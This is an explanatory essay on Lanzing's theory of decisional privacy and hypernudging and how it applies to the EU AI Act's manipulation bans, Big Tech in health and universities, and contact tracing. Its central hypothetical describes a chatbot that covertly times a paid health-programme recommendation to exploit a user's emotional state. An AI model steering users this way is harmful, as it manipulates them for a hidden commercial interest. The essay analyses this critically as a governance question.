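# How Marjolein Lanzing's arguments about surveillance and Big Tech bear on AI governance

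## Lanzing's account of privacy and the fitness tracker that steers its user

Marjolein Lanzing is a philosopher of technology at the University of Amsterdam who writes about privacy, manipulation, surveillance and the power of large technology companies. She developed her arguments by examining particular technologies, including fitness trackers, Covid contact-tracing apps and menstrual-cycle apps. Her account of privacy comes from her work on fitness trackers. Related questions now arise in AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions through which societies try to control how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. These include how far a chatbot may go in persuading its user, what role AI companies should have in public institutions, and whose personal data may be used to train a model.

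Lanzing's doctoral thesis at Eindhoven University of Technology, *The transparent self* (2019), examined what self-tracking does to people and their relationships. She builds on the privacy theory of the philosopher Beate Roessler, who was one of her supervisors. As a postdoctoral researcher at Radboud University in Nijmegen, she studied Google's move into health care in a project led by the philosopher Tamar Sharon. Her current project at the University of Amsterdam, which runs until 2029, is about algorithmic surveillance, such as fraud-detection and policing software. She is also on the board of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation whose positions are not necessarily hers. According to a 2026 conference biography, PublicSpaces' *Marjolein Lanzing*, she is working on a popular science book.

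Lanzing's work on AI covers online manipulation, algorithmic discrimination and facial recognition. A limited search of the web and the news found no statement by her on the EU's AI Act, the training of AI models or catastrophic risk from AI, though such statements may exist. Unless one appears, applying her arguments to those subjects is an inference and cannot count as her view.

### Two kinds of privacy

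Informational privacy is reasonable control over who has access to information about oneself, and how much. Lanzing takes the idea from Alan Westin, who formulated it classically in 1967, and from Helen Nissenbaum, who tied it to context. For example, a patient can reasonably expect that what she tells her doctor will not reach her insurer. In a 2016 article, Lanzing imagines an employee, Charles, who accepts a wearable tracker from his employer in exchange for free health insurance. The employer sees his readings, but Charles assumes that they stay with him or go at most to his own physician. Even if the employer never acts on the readings, Charles has lost something, because he no longer knows who his audience is and so cannot choose how to present himself to it.

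Decisional privacy is protection against unwanted interference in one's decisions and actions by parties who have no business in them. American courts used the idea to ground reproductive freedom, most famously in *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which the Supreme Court overturned in 2022. Lanzing draws her definition from the philosophers Anita Allen and Roessler. Some writers confine decisional privacy to intimate matters such as marriage and childbearing, while Roessler extends it to everyday conduct and whole ways of life. Lanzing assumes the broader version for her argument without committing herself to it. Interference here includes commenting on or interpreting a person's choices as well as steering them.

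In *The drawbacks of the digital era*, a 2019 interview with Eindhoven's university magazine Cursor, Lanzing explained decisional privacy in terms of who has permission to interfere in a person's decisions and how much control that person has over the interference. Her example was Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used personal information held by Facebook to influence voters without their realising it. Informational privacy explains why it was wrong to take the data much better than it explains why it was wrong to use the data to influence voters.

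Both kinds of privacy are relational, meaning that who may know or comment depends on the relationship. In Lanzing's example, a boss oversteps by commenting on how an employee raises her children, but the employee's partner may make the same remark because they raise the children together. This relational view also answers a common complaint that such rights presuppose an individual who decides everything alone. Following the political theorist Jean Cohen, Lanzing argues that people take their values from partners and communities and talk their choices through with them, and that decisional privacy governs who has a say in those choices without excluding everyone.

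Lanzing also borrowed the claim that the two kinds of privacy belong together. Bert-Jaap Koops and colleagues had argued in 2017 that informational privacy is entangled with the other kinds, including decisional privacy. In a 2018 paper, Lanzing applied their thesis to software that uses people's data to steer them, and objected to the habit of judging such software by informational privacy alone. That habit did exist, and it persisted. Bjørlo (2024), in *Freedom from interference*, reviewed 333 marketing research papers and found that 148 defined, explained or measured privacy in some form, but none of the 148 used the term decisional privacy.

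### From nudge to hypernudge

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a change in choice architecture that predictably alters what people do without removing any options or changing economic incentives. Choice architecture is the way options are selected, ordered and presented. Red arrows on the floor that point to the staircase are a nudge, but locking the lift is not, because it removes an option. Critics replied that nudges can manipulate people. Lanzing understands manipulation as intentional but hidden steering of choices that bypasses a person's rational decision-making. Arrows that work on people who never reflect on them come fairly close to manipulation in this sense.

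Thaler answered in 2015 with three conditions for a good nudge. It should be transparent and never misleading. Opting out should be as easy as possible, preferably with one mouse click. And there should be good reason to believe that the nudge makes the person better off. Lanzing grants, for the sake of argument, that a nudge that meets all three conditions is tolerable. She then asks whether a nudge that relies on large amounts of personal data could meet them.

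The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" in 2017 for steering people by continually personalising their options with data about them and others. One of her examples is Google Maps, which redraws a driver's route as the traffic and the driver's position change. A fitness tracker can work the same way, comparing the wearer's steps with her own record, the average for her age and sex, and the performance of other users, and adjusting its prompts accordingly.

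Lanzing tests three features of hypernudges against Thaler's conditions. Real-time personalisation lets a company rearrange the options of millions of people at once, each in a different way, whereas the arrows on the floor are the same for everyone. Prediction lets the software learn from every response which prompt works on whom. Both features make the steering more persuasive and so harder to escape, and in many services users cannot opt out with one click but have to quit altogether. Lanzing considers the third feature, hiddenness, the most important. The prompts blend into the interface, and few users know the reasoning or commercial aim behind them. A hidden hypernudge fails the transparency condition outright. It also cannot meet the welfare condition, because nobody outside the company can check whether the advice serves the wearer or the company's sales.

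She adds that recommender systems break even the basic promise of nudging, which was to keep all options available. A user may see ten posts out of a hundred and never learn what the other ninety were. Lanzing overreaches when she suggests that this could amount to coercion. A filter that the user cannot see is better classed as manipulation, because a person who is coerced ordinarily knows about the threat. Bjørlo makes the same distinction, treating persuasion and coercion as overt and manipulation as covert.

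In the behavioural science paper *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, Mills (2022) examines the three features more closely and argues that personalisation does not separate hypernudges from ordinary nudges. For example, one American programme texted school students different reminders about their student aid applications, depending on how far each had got, using only an existing text-message system and a short script. Mills says hypernudges differ instead in how fast they change and how many sources of data feed the change. Mills therefore defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that change over time and in response to feedback.

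Speed humps and navigation apps differ in what happens when a driver ignores them. A speed hump does nothing more once she has crossed it at full speed, but the app keeps giving new instructions until she complies or switches it off. Mills credits Lanzing with the observation that leaving a hypernudge means leaving the service, and treats this as a burden on the user. Each refusal takes a little effort, the prompts continue, and leaving a social network for good also means losing contact with friends there.

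Mills is more doubtful about hiddenness. Several experiments have found that ordinary nudges still work when their designers disclose them, and Lanzing's complaint about concealed commercial motives applies to any company that nudges, whether or not it uses an algorithm. But Mills allows that the technology may make a transparent hypernudge impossible, and knows of no experiment that has tried one. If hypernudges were fully disclosed, Lanzing's charge of manipulation would fail, because she defines manipulation as hidden. Her charge that they violate decisional privacy could stand, since that kind of violation can happen openly, as when the boss comments on an employee's children.

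The 2018 paper offers little evidence of how strongly hypernudges steer people. Lanzing cites research in which individually tailored health advice changed behaviour more effectively, and says that most self-tracking technologies were still at an early stage. She argues about what such devices could do in the hands of a company or a government, but does not measure their actual effects.

### The loop, and an app that advises a user to drink less

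Lanzing describes the hypernudge as a loop. The tracker records what the wearer decides and does. Software compares her record with those of other people and predicts how she will respond to different prompts. The company's system then orders her options based on that prediction, and her choice becomes data for the next round. In each round, the company learns more about her decisions, which reduces her informational privacy, and uses what it has learned to intervene in them, which reduces her decisional privacy.

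Her cases show how far the information can spread. The makers of the We-Vibe, a vibrator with a companion app, collected data on its use and linked them to customers' e-mail addresses without consent. Some health insurers adjust premiums for clients who wear a tracker and reach set goals. Lanzing also imagines an employer who asks an employee to explain location data showing that he or she was out in Amsterdam at two in the morning before an important meeting. In another case, a runner gets alarming health warnings or is refused insurance because she runs in a postcode with poor public health. This case is awkward for any theory based on control over one's own information, because much of the harm comes from data about her neighbours.

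Lanzing's most important example is an algorithm that gives a user feedback on cutting down her drinking. Along with the feedback, it recommends three self-help books, suggests seeing a physician and names three nearby, or recommends several insurance policies. She can ignore all of it and plan her life as she pleases, so she still has autonomy in Lanzing's sense, which is leading a life of one's own choosing, by values one identifies with, within relationships that support this. Lanzing nevertheless counts the episode as a violation of decisional privacy. The same advice would be unremarkable from the user's doctor, but it is wrong here because it comes from a commercial party, because it concerns health, where people do not reasonably expect such a party to intervene, and because the user is unaware of the algorithm and the interests behind it.

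Because Lanzing keeps the two concepts apart, she can object to intrusions without waiting until someone has lost her autonomy. A single intrusion seldom has that effect. But many intrusions, in every part of life and tailored to the person, may leave her unable to tell whether she is acting on her own reasons or somebody else's, a danger for which Lanzing cites the philosopher Stanley Benn.

The weak spot is the phrase "reasonably expect". If it means what people actually expect, the example was weak even in 2018. Someone who buys a Fitbit is buying coaching from a company, and people install drinking apps to hear about their drinking, so only the insurance offer is unexpected. Expectations also adapt, so the more companies intervene in health, the less there would be to object to. If the phrase means what people are entitled to expect, the example is stronger, but it then needs a reason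 why commerce should stay out of decisions about health, which an appeal to expectations cannot provide. Sharon's idea of sphere transgressions, in which a company turns its digital advantage into power in another domain, offers such a reason.

### Three objections and Lanzing's replies

Lanzing considers the objection that users make a fair trade when they give up data in return for help in running their lives. She accepts that technology that collects data can support autonomy, but denies that it ever truly does so when a party that should have no part in the decision steers the user in ways and for reasons the user cannot see. She adds that self-tracking without a commercial owner is unlikely to become widespread, since selling data is part of most business plans.

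Lanzing's "ever truly" is stronger than her argument supports. She argues that decisional privacy can suffer while autonomy remains, so she cannot rule out a device that violates decisional privacy and still, on balance, strengthens autonomy. Her 2016 article includes a woman with Parkinson's disease whose self-tracking gave her more say over her medication doses. The woman used the data in conversations with her neurologist, where they belonged. If the device's maker had also sold the data, it would have wronged her, but she would still have benefited from the tracking. The narrower, defensible conclusion is that such a benefit does not excuse the violation, particularly where a company could provide the benefit without violating privacy.

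The second objection is that anyone who uses a tracker consents to how it works. Lanzing replies that people can't consent to practices hidden from them, and that they bring expectations to a new device from older settings such as the doctor's office. Companies also change their policies and buy one another. A year after her paper came out, Google made a deal to buy Fitbit for more than two billion dollars. The deal included Fitbit's database of users' health data, as Cursor noted, and people who had accepted Fitbit's terms in 2017 had not agreed to Google having that data.

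Mills gives grounds to doubt that better disclosure could repair consent. Facebook's news feed selected around 300 posts a day for a typical user from about 1,500, and in 2013 its engineering manager said the selection involved up to 100,000 variables. Even a user who could adjust a few settings would not know what the rest of the system was doing. This supports Lanzing's view where systems are complex and constantly revised. It does not apply to the simpler case where a company asks one clear question about one use of the data and abides by the answer, and her reply leaves room for such consent.

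The remaining advice is to stop using the device. Lanzing answers that doing without, or paying for a more private alternative, takes resources that not everyone has, and that employers, insurers and even charities increasingly press trackers on people. *Between Empowerment and Manipulation* (Sax, 2021), a thesis on commercial health apps, describes one such case. The Dutch bank ING gave employees a smartwatch, an app turned the readings into a personal "wellness quotient", and the programme became part of the formal annual evaluation. An employee there can hardly stop wearing the watch. Lanzing's reply is weaker for someone who bought a tracker on a whim, and quitting may then be sensible.

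Lanzing's main point, though, is that telling users to quit makes individuals responsible for a political problem. *Life in a time of the quantified self*, TU Eindhoven's summary of her thesis, reports the same view, that protection is the task of policymakers, legislators and the large technology companies. That holds even if every user could quit without trouble.

### Is privacy the right concept?

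Later writers have taken up decisional privacy and changed it. Bjørlo proposes it as an explicit part of consumer privacy, alongside informational privacy, and cites Lanzing for the claim that the two complement each other. But Bjørlo defines interference as covert or otherwise unethical encroachment on a consumer's decision-making, and contrasts it with open persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh. This definition is easier to apply to marketing, because marketing exists to influence people. It also shifts the question from who is interfering to how they do it. Lanzing considers the boss's candid opinion on child-rearing a clear violation, but under Bjørlo's definition it is one only if something else about it is unethical.

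Sax goes further and does not base his analysis on privacy at all. Health apps need personal data to learn how to steer their users, so privacy can protect users by withholding that data. Sax therefore considers privacy important but secondary, because it addresses a precondition of manipulation and not manipulation itself. He also describes a "privacy reflex", the habit of asking about privacy as soon as a service collects data, and concludes that privacy already gets plenty of attention. In a footnote he agrees with Lanzing that decisional privacy can begin to address manipulation, but he expects a fuller account from combining theories of manipulation and autonomy. Roessler supervised both Sax's and Lanzing's theses.

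Sax's criticism is sound against informational privacy but has less force against Lanzing, who revived decisional privacy to fill that very gap. The two approaches also pick out different wrongs. For Sax, who follows Daniel Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, manipulation means influencing a person's decisions by targeting her weaknesses in a way that is not meant to be fully transparent to her. If a user invites a coaching app to comment on her fitness and it then plays on her insecurities to sell a subscription, it manipulates her, even though it had some legitimate role in the decision. An insurer that writes to her openly and accurately about her drinking does not manipulate her, because it exploits no weakness and hides nothing, but it still interferes in a decision that is none of its business.

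The choice of concept also has legal consequences. Lanzing acknowledges that the European legal tradition has no concept of decisional privacy. The closest she finds is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and, with it, personal development and self-determination. Sax can draw on the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which was written for dealings between companies and consumers. Sax argues that the directive's ban on aggressive practices, including undue influence, can cover manipulative health apps.

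## Chatbots that persuade, and the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation

The consumer directive that Sax relies on dates from 2005, long before chatbots could give health advice. Since 2 February 2025, the EU has also had a ban aimed specifically at manipulation by AI. It is among the outright prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Lanzing's paper on hypernudging was published six years before the Act, so any comparison between the two is an inference from her argument.

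### What Article 5 forbids

Two of the Act's bans concern steering people. Article 5(1)(a) covers harmfully manipulating or deceiving anyone, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply to companies that put an AI system on the market and to those that use one. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

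The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which the European Commission published in February and formally adopted in July, give the fullest official interpretation of the ban. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if an AI system uses one of three kinds of technique. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, such as an image shown too briefly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Commission reads "purposefully manipulative" techniques as those that are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses.

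The Act's ban is wider than Lanzing's concept of manipulation, which covers only steering that is both hidden and intended. The ban includes influence that a person notices but cannot resist, and it does not require any human to intend the manipulation. The Commission mentions systems that pick up manipulative techniques from their training data, or from training that rewards answers people rate highly.

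The technique must also materially distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. An authority need not prove that this has happened, only that the system has this aim or is likely to have this effect. The Commission borrows the average-person standard from consumer law, but lets authorities consider a particular individual where the steering is so personalised that this standard is of little use. That exception matters for chatbots because every user has a different conversation.

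Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. Its severity, duration and reversibility help determine whether it is significant, as do the number of people affected and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and passing discomfort are normally not serious enough.

A system breaks the ban in Article 5(1)(b) if it exploits one of the listed vulnerabilities, materially distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. It need not use any special technique or impair an informed decision. The article may protect someone who is deep in debt or temporarily out of work, but not someone who is merely lonely, because loneliness can happen to anybody. The Commission adds that exploiting loneliness may fall under Article 5(1)(a). This is relevant to companion chatbots. The Commission contrasts a chatbot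 that makes users emotionally dependent, and so puts them at risk of suicide, with one that is simply more engaging because it seems human.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act. According to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the amendment added two bans to Article 5 that apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent and those that produce child sexual abuse material. The bans on manipulation and exploitation did not change.

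The amendment did change who enforces the bans. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is now solely responsible, with some exceptions, for supervising chatbots whose maker also built the underlying model, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. No authority appears to have published a decision against a chatbot under either ban, so for now anyone interpreting them has to rely on the Commission's examples instead of case law.

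### A chatbot that remembers, advises and advertises

The main chatbots already have most of the features needed for personalised commercial steering, though their makers have promised to keep some of them separate. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all draw on what a user said in earlier conversations. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, starting with adults in the United States on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them apart from the answers and leave them out of conversations about health. Since December 2025 Meta has used conversations with its AI assistant to choose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, at first only outside the EU. It said it would not use what people told the assistant about their health. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would carry no advertising. The companies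 set these commitments themselves and can revise them.

Suppose another company makes no such promises. Over several months, a woman has told its chatbot that she sleeps badly, drinks most evenings and is ashamed of it. When she asks how to cut down, the chatbot gives sensible advice and then recommends an online programme that costs thirty euros a month. The seller has paid for the recommendation. The software has also detected from her earlier replies that she responds to reassurance late in the evening, so it makes the suggestion then and words it reassuringly. She doesn't know about the payment or the timing. The programme is harmless and about as good as the free ones.

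By the test Lanzing applied to the drinking app, this violates decisional privacy, because a commercial party is steering a decision about the user's health without her knowledge. The chatbot case also avoids a weakness in the original example. The woman invited the chatbot to comment on her drinking, but she did not invite the seller of the programme, whose involvement she cannot detect. The AI Act separately requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, but she could know that and still not know who paid for the answer.

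The kind of technique that Article 5(1)(a) covers is probably present. One of the European Commission's examples of manipulation is an advertising system that secretly detects consumers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. One could argue that her behaviour was materially distorted, since she might have chosen a free programme if she had known about the payment.

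The case for a ban fails because the harm is not significant enough. The Commission places manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm outside Article 5, and for most people, thirty euros a month for a harmless programme is not a significant loss. An authority also cannot easily add together the small losses of a million users. The Commission says that the number of people affected helps to show that a harm is significant, but also that the effect on individuals must be material and significant in each case.

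The ban could apply if the facts were slightly different. If the chatbot persuaded a heavy drinker to stop overnight without seeing a doctor, the harm could be severe, because sudden withdrawal can be dangerous. The Commission describes a similar case, in which a well-being chatbot pushes users into strenuous exercise without rest or water and someone has a heart attack. If the provider failed to take suitable precautions, the ban covers that chatbot even if the provider never intended the result. And if the woman were deep in debt and the chatbot exploited her situation, Article 5(1)(b) could apply, and paying thirty euros a month would do her more harm.

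The Commission also gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get users to stop smoking. It places the chatbot outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. The chatbot meets Thaler's condition on welfare but not his condition on transparency. Under Lanzing's test, though, it would violate decisional privacy if a company ran it for profit without telling users how it worked, however many of them stopped smoking.

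Other EU law may still cover practices that the AI Act leaves out. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm. It forbids misleading practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a commercial decision she would not otherwise have taken. Hiding a payment for a recommendation may well qualify.

Lanzing's view is harder to defend if the company clearly labels the recommendation as an advertisement and explains why the user is seeing it. The Commission would then probably regard it as persuasion, because its aims are disclosed and people can judge it for themselves. Nor could the company be accused of hidden steering. The remaining objection would be that a seller doesn't belong in a conversation about someone's drinking, even if it identifies itself, and that objection needs a firmer basis than users' expectations.

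### How well does covert persuasion work?

Lanzing assumes that hidden, personalised steering is powerful. The philosophers Benn and Lazar give reason to doubt this in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*. They conclude from research on targeted online advertising that such advertising has only a small chance of changing what any one person does. They were writing in 2021 about advertisements, feeds and search results, and a chatbot that talks with its users at length may have more influence.

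Secrecy does not always help either. Benn and Lazar cite work by Elizabeth Aguirre and colleagues from 2015, in which advertisers who personalised their messages without saying so did worse than trusted brands that did it openly. They also cite Kim, Barasz and John, who found in 2018 that openness about personalisation made people more resistant if they did not already trust the brand. Hiding its methods may therefore help a seller only if people distrust it, and may hurt it otherwise.

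Research on advertising applies less to the woman and her drinking, because an advertiser has to persuade her, while the chatbot determines which programmes she hears about. She is unlikely to pick a free one that it never mentions. Measuring how strongly chatbots steer people in this way would require experiments that track purchases or health decisions.

Whether Article 5 prohibits a chatbot's persuasion depends on more than how far it moves people's opinions. Suppose one chatbot secretly argued with its users about a new tax for two months and moved their opinions by one percentage point, while another argued openly and moved them much further. The covert campaign would be hard to classify as material distortion, and the open one would normally count as lawful persuasion. There is a good reason to treat them differently. Someone who knows that a chatbot is trying to persuade her can check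 its arguments, ask for the other side or leave, and a large change of mind may simply mean that the arguments were good. Openness is no defence if the arguments are false, but in that case too, Article 5 applies only where significant harm is likely.

Lanzing's objection applies even if the effect is small, because decisional privacy concerns who may take part in a decision. A company that secretly argues with its users for two months has interfered with them even if nobody changes their mind. Benn and Lazar give a comparable example in their discussion of surveillance. Cutting off a little of a sleeping person's hair to benefit others would be wrong without consent, even if the sleeper never noticed.

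Decisional privacy alone gives a regulator little help in setting priorities. A sponsored book recommendation and a campaign to keep patients away from their doctors may both violate it, and the regulator has to look at their effects to judge which is worse.

### Wrongs to individuals and power over populations

Benn and Lazar think objections about individual users miss most of what is wrong with "automated influence", their term for using AI to analyse people's data and target them with attempts to change their behaviour. They distinguish "interactional" objections, about what one party does to another, from "structural" ones, about how a practice distributes power, knowledge and resources, and about effects that are slight for each person but large in total.

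They accept that automated influence can manipulate individuals, and unlike Lanzing, they think manipulation can be entirely open. They also find it troubling when a company tailors a message and conceals a fact that would make it less effective, as with the hidden payment in the chatbot example. But they think the wrong to each person is usually fairly minor, partly because the attempts seldom succeed. Choosing one product over another usually matters little, and people are harder to sway when the stakes are higher.

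Benn and Lazar add that manipulation wrongs each person less when it has a slim chance of success, because it shows them less disrespect. They hold that when the odds are slim, a failed attempt is not much less wrong than a successful one. If manipulating someone against the odds were also as bad as manipulating someone with near certainty, then everyone whom a long-shot campaign failed to influence would have almost as serious a complaint as a person whom a manipulator was nearly sure to control. Benn and Lazar find this implausible.

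Their greater worry is what they call stochastic manipulation, which has little chance of changing any one person's behaviour but shifts the behaviour of a group. A few percentage points, or even a fraction of one, can decide an election. In the tax example, a one-point shift would matter little to any single user, but it could settle a close referendum if it carried over from opinions to votes. A few companies would then hold great power over public life without legitimate authority, and only they would know how well their methods worked. Benn and Lazar argue that even ineffective manipulation does damage when people believe it works, because citizens who think others are under someone's control stop deliberating with them in good faith.

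The argument about slim odds is weaker against claims about decisional privacy than against claims about manipulation. A failed attempt at manipulation doesn't control anyone's decision, but a company can intrude on a decision without changing it. The structural objection still holds, because it is compatible with companies wronging individual users. A regulator examining conversations one by one could find thousands of small violations and still overlook the concentration of power behind them.

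Lanzing came close to this point in 2018, when she warned that hypernudges expose many people at once to a constant barrage of intrusions, which she called structural interference. But she is mainly concerned with the effects that accumulate in one person's life, while Benn and Lazar are concerned with those that accumulate across a population, where each person may be steered only slightly. A chatbot with a long memory and hundreds of millions of users could have both effects.

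Article 5 can deal with some of the accumulation that worries Lanzing, since the Commission counts cumulative effects when it assesses harm. But if ten companies each intrude a little on the same person, an authority would presumably have to assess ten separate systems. The ban is even less suited to stochastic manipulation, because the effect on each individual is so small. Benn and Lazar don't offer an easy remedy either, because somebody would have to set limits on what these systems promote. Leaving that to the technology companies would add to their power, and Benn and Lazar think giving it to governments would be even more dangerous.

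### The Digital Services Act and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, is partly structural. Very large platforms and search engines must assess and reduce the systemic risks that their design and algorithms create, even if no one has shown harm to a particular user. Online platforms may not use deceptive design, such as screens that mislead or pressure people into choices they did not intend. They must disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems, and very large ones must offer a version that does not rely on profiling, which gives users something like Thaler's easy opt-out. Platforms also may not target advertisements by profiling people on sensitive data, including health data. That rule would suit Lanzing's argument well, but it restricts the data used to target advertisements and does not keep sellers out of health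 decisions altogether.

The EU wrote these rules for services that spread information to the public, so they do not fit private chatbot conversations very well. They matter most when a company builds a chatbot into a very large platform or search engine, or when the chatbot itself qualifies as one. In those cases, under the 2026 amendment, the risk assessment required by the Digital Services Act is the starting point, and the AI Office can still enforce Article 5 afterwards.

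The planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to update consumer law for online services. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 on subjects including deceptive and addictive design and unfair personalisation, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Any proposal would need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law. For now, a user whose chatbot hides that its health advice is sponsored would probably have a stronger case under the 2005 directive than under the AI Act.

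## Technology companies in public health and universities

Lanzing's objection to the presence of sellers in conversations about someone's drinking needs a firmer basis than users' expectations. The political philosopher Michael Walzer offers one in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), where he argues that advantage in one sphere of life should not give someone advantage in another. Tamar Sharon extended his theory to technology companies, and uses the term "sphere transgressions" for their moves into domains such as health and education.

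### Walzer's spheres and Sharon's extension

Walzer divides social life into spheres, each with its own goods and its own principle for distributing them. Medical care should go to people who need it, jobs to people who merit them, and commodities to people who buy them in free exchange. People should gain political power by persuading their fellow citizens as equals. Walzer accepts inequality within a sphere, such as the sick getting more treatment than the healthy. He considers it unjust when money also buys political power, or when a politician gets better medical care than other patients.

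This supports Lanzing's judgement about the drinking app, although using Walzer to defend her 2018 argument is an inference. Advice about drinking belongs to health, so it should depend on the person's need. A company that pays for a recommendation uses money to change that advice, and labelling the recommendation as paid does not undo the change. The argument is weaker against an advertisement that appears beside the advice without affecting it.

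In *Blind-sided by privacy?*, Sharon (2020) argues that technology companies convert a legitimate advantage in making digital products into illegitimate power in health and politics. Hospitals and ministries want software and data analysis, so the companies that are good at these get a say in matters that should depend on medical knowledge or democratic accountability. In *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres* (2021), Sharon adds that critics focus too narrowly on the profit motive. Companies also promise efficiency and more power for patients, and many doctors and researchers welcome those promises. Even sincere promises can displace something of value, such as care for people who cannot manage their own health.

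Sharon's work suggests several effects to look for, all of which can occur without a breach of privacy. A public institution may come to depend on a company for an essential service. The company may gain influence over the institution's agenda, such as which diseases researchers study. It may also bring in values such as speed and standardisation, at the expense of skills that outsiders do not notice.

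The concept is Sharon's, but Lanzing worked in the project that developed it. Sphere Transgression Watch's *About us* page lists her as a substantial contributor to the project's online tool, which records large technology companies' moves into new sectors. She also applies the concept in *Traveling technology and perverted logics* (2024), which examines Palantir, a security software company that moved into health during the pandemic by offering tools to monitor the spread of Covid-19. She warns of dominance, new dependencies and a lack of returns to the public, and argues that critics who discuss only data protection miss these risks. She thinks Palantir may be an especially harmful case because of its history in security, which includes work for the American immigration agency ICE that human rights organisations had condemned.

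### Contact tracing on Apple's and Google's terms

In spring 2020, European governments wanted apps that would warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. The European Commission called for a common approach on 8 April. On 10 April, Apple and Google announced a joint system on which health authorities could build such apps for iPhones and Android phones. Lanzing, Lievevrouw and Siffels (2022) trace in *It Takes Two to Techno-Tango* how most EU countries came to use this system.

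Each phone sends out a random number over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and stores the numbers it receives from phones nearby. The numbers change every 10 to 20 minutes. If a user tests positive and agrees to share the result, other phones check their stored numbers for a match and warn their owners if they find one. The system does not record anyone's location. It is also decentralised, meaning that the matching happens on people's phones and not in a government database.

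The two companies allowed only one app per country and would not support centralised designs, in which a health authority collects the contacts and decides whom to warn. A government could build an app without them, but Apple restricted how such an app could use Bluetooth while running in the background, so it would not work properly for many iPhone users. French officials asked for a way round these limits, and according to Sharon the companies answered that they would work only with decentralised technology. France went ahead with its own centralised app. Latvia adopted the companies' system, but one of its representatives complained of a "Silicon Valley-built brick wall" and asked whether Apple or Google should tell an elected government what it may put in an app.

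Some public health officials had a medical reason to want a central database: they hoped it would let them check the contacts that phones recorded and send fewer false alarms. Bluetooth can detect a phone through a wall or as far as 30 metres away, so many of the contacts it records pose no risk of infection. A human contact tracer asks what two people were doing together and for how long, and helps those at risk arrange food and childcare during quarantine. Privacy advocates had good reasons to fear government databases like this. Governments should have weighed the medical benefits against the privacy risks, but Apple and Google had largely made that decision for them.

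Most of the public debate was about privacy, on which the companies did well. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, backed their system at once, as did the academics who had designed a similar one. Sharon notes that some experts still saw privacy risks, but argues that even a flawless design would leave open who decides how a country traces infections. Good privacy protection can even help a company enter a new sector, because it addresses the objection officials are most used to hearing. Lanzing has replied that privacy still deserves priority in some cases.

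### The part played by governments

Lanzing, Lievevrouw and Siffels accept that the companies had great power, but do not think dependence explains the whole episode. They call it a "techno-tango", in which public authorities and companies shape the technology and the policy together and take turns leading. The EU had spent years building up its data protection law. The companies, which were facing antitrust cases and EU penalties, offered a design that fitted that law. On 17 April the Commission advised against using location data and judged decentralised storage the most compatible with EU law. About 300 scientists publicly supported decentralised apps and applauded the companies' initiative. The EU had in effect moved from making rules for these companies to working with them.

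The timing leaves some doubt about who influenced whom. Apple and Google announced their plan a week before the Commission issued its detailed guidance, so the guidance cannot have shaped the original version. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied since 2018, could have, and Sharon reports that the academics' design was an inspiration. Lanzing and colleagues infer the EU's influence mostly from how well the system matched EU rules, and they present their proposal as tentative.

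They also concede that building an efficient app without the companies was difficult and perhaps impossible. Governments and companies can both shape a technology without having equal power over it, and a government that disliked the companies' terms could not replace the software on its citizens' phones. The paper is stronger on responsibility, where they ask why most governments chose to judge the system mainly by its compliance with the GDPR and gave less weight to digital sovereignty, meaning democratic control over digital infrastructure, which seems to have mattered more to France. Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon have since taken up the point in *Sphere transgressions* (2024), writing that the demand for digital products deserves as much scrutiny as the companies that supply them.

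### ChatGPT at California State University

At California State University, much of the demand came from the university's own leaders. In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that it would provide ChatGPT Edu, a version of its chatbot for educational institutions, to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff on the university's 23 campuses. OpenAI did not mention the price, but an article from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), citing the signed agreement, reports that it was 16.9 million dollars for eighteen months. The comparison between this case and contact tracing is an inference that neither Lanzing nor Sharon makes in these papers.

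The university renewed the contract in May 2026 for three years at 13 million dollars a year, according to Local News Matters (2026). The monthly cost rose from about 940,000 dollars to nearly 1.1 million while the university faced 144 million dollars in budget cuts. The new price is about 24 dollars a year for each student and staff member, but only about 47 per cent of students and staff had activated their accounts, according to Torres's (2026) *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract*.

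The university depends on OpenAI far less than European governments depended on Apple and Google. It can choose another chatbot or none when the contract ends. Cancelling the contract would not stop most students from using ChatGPT. In the university's autumn 2025 survey, which drew more than 94,000 responses, 84 per cent of students said they used it. Only about a quarter of those students used the university's version, and most used the free one, according to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026).

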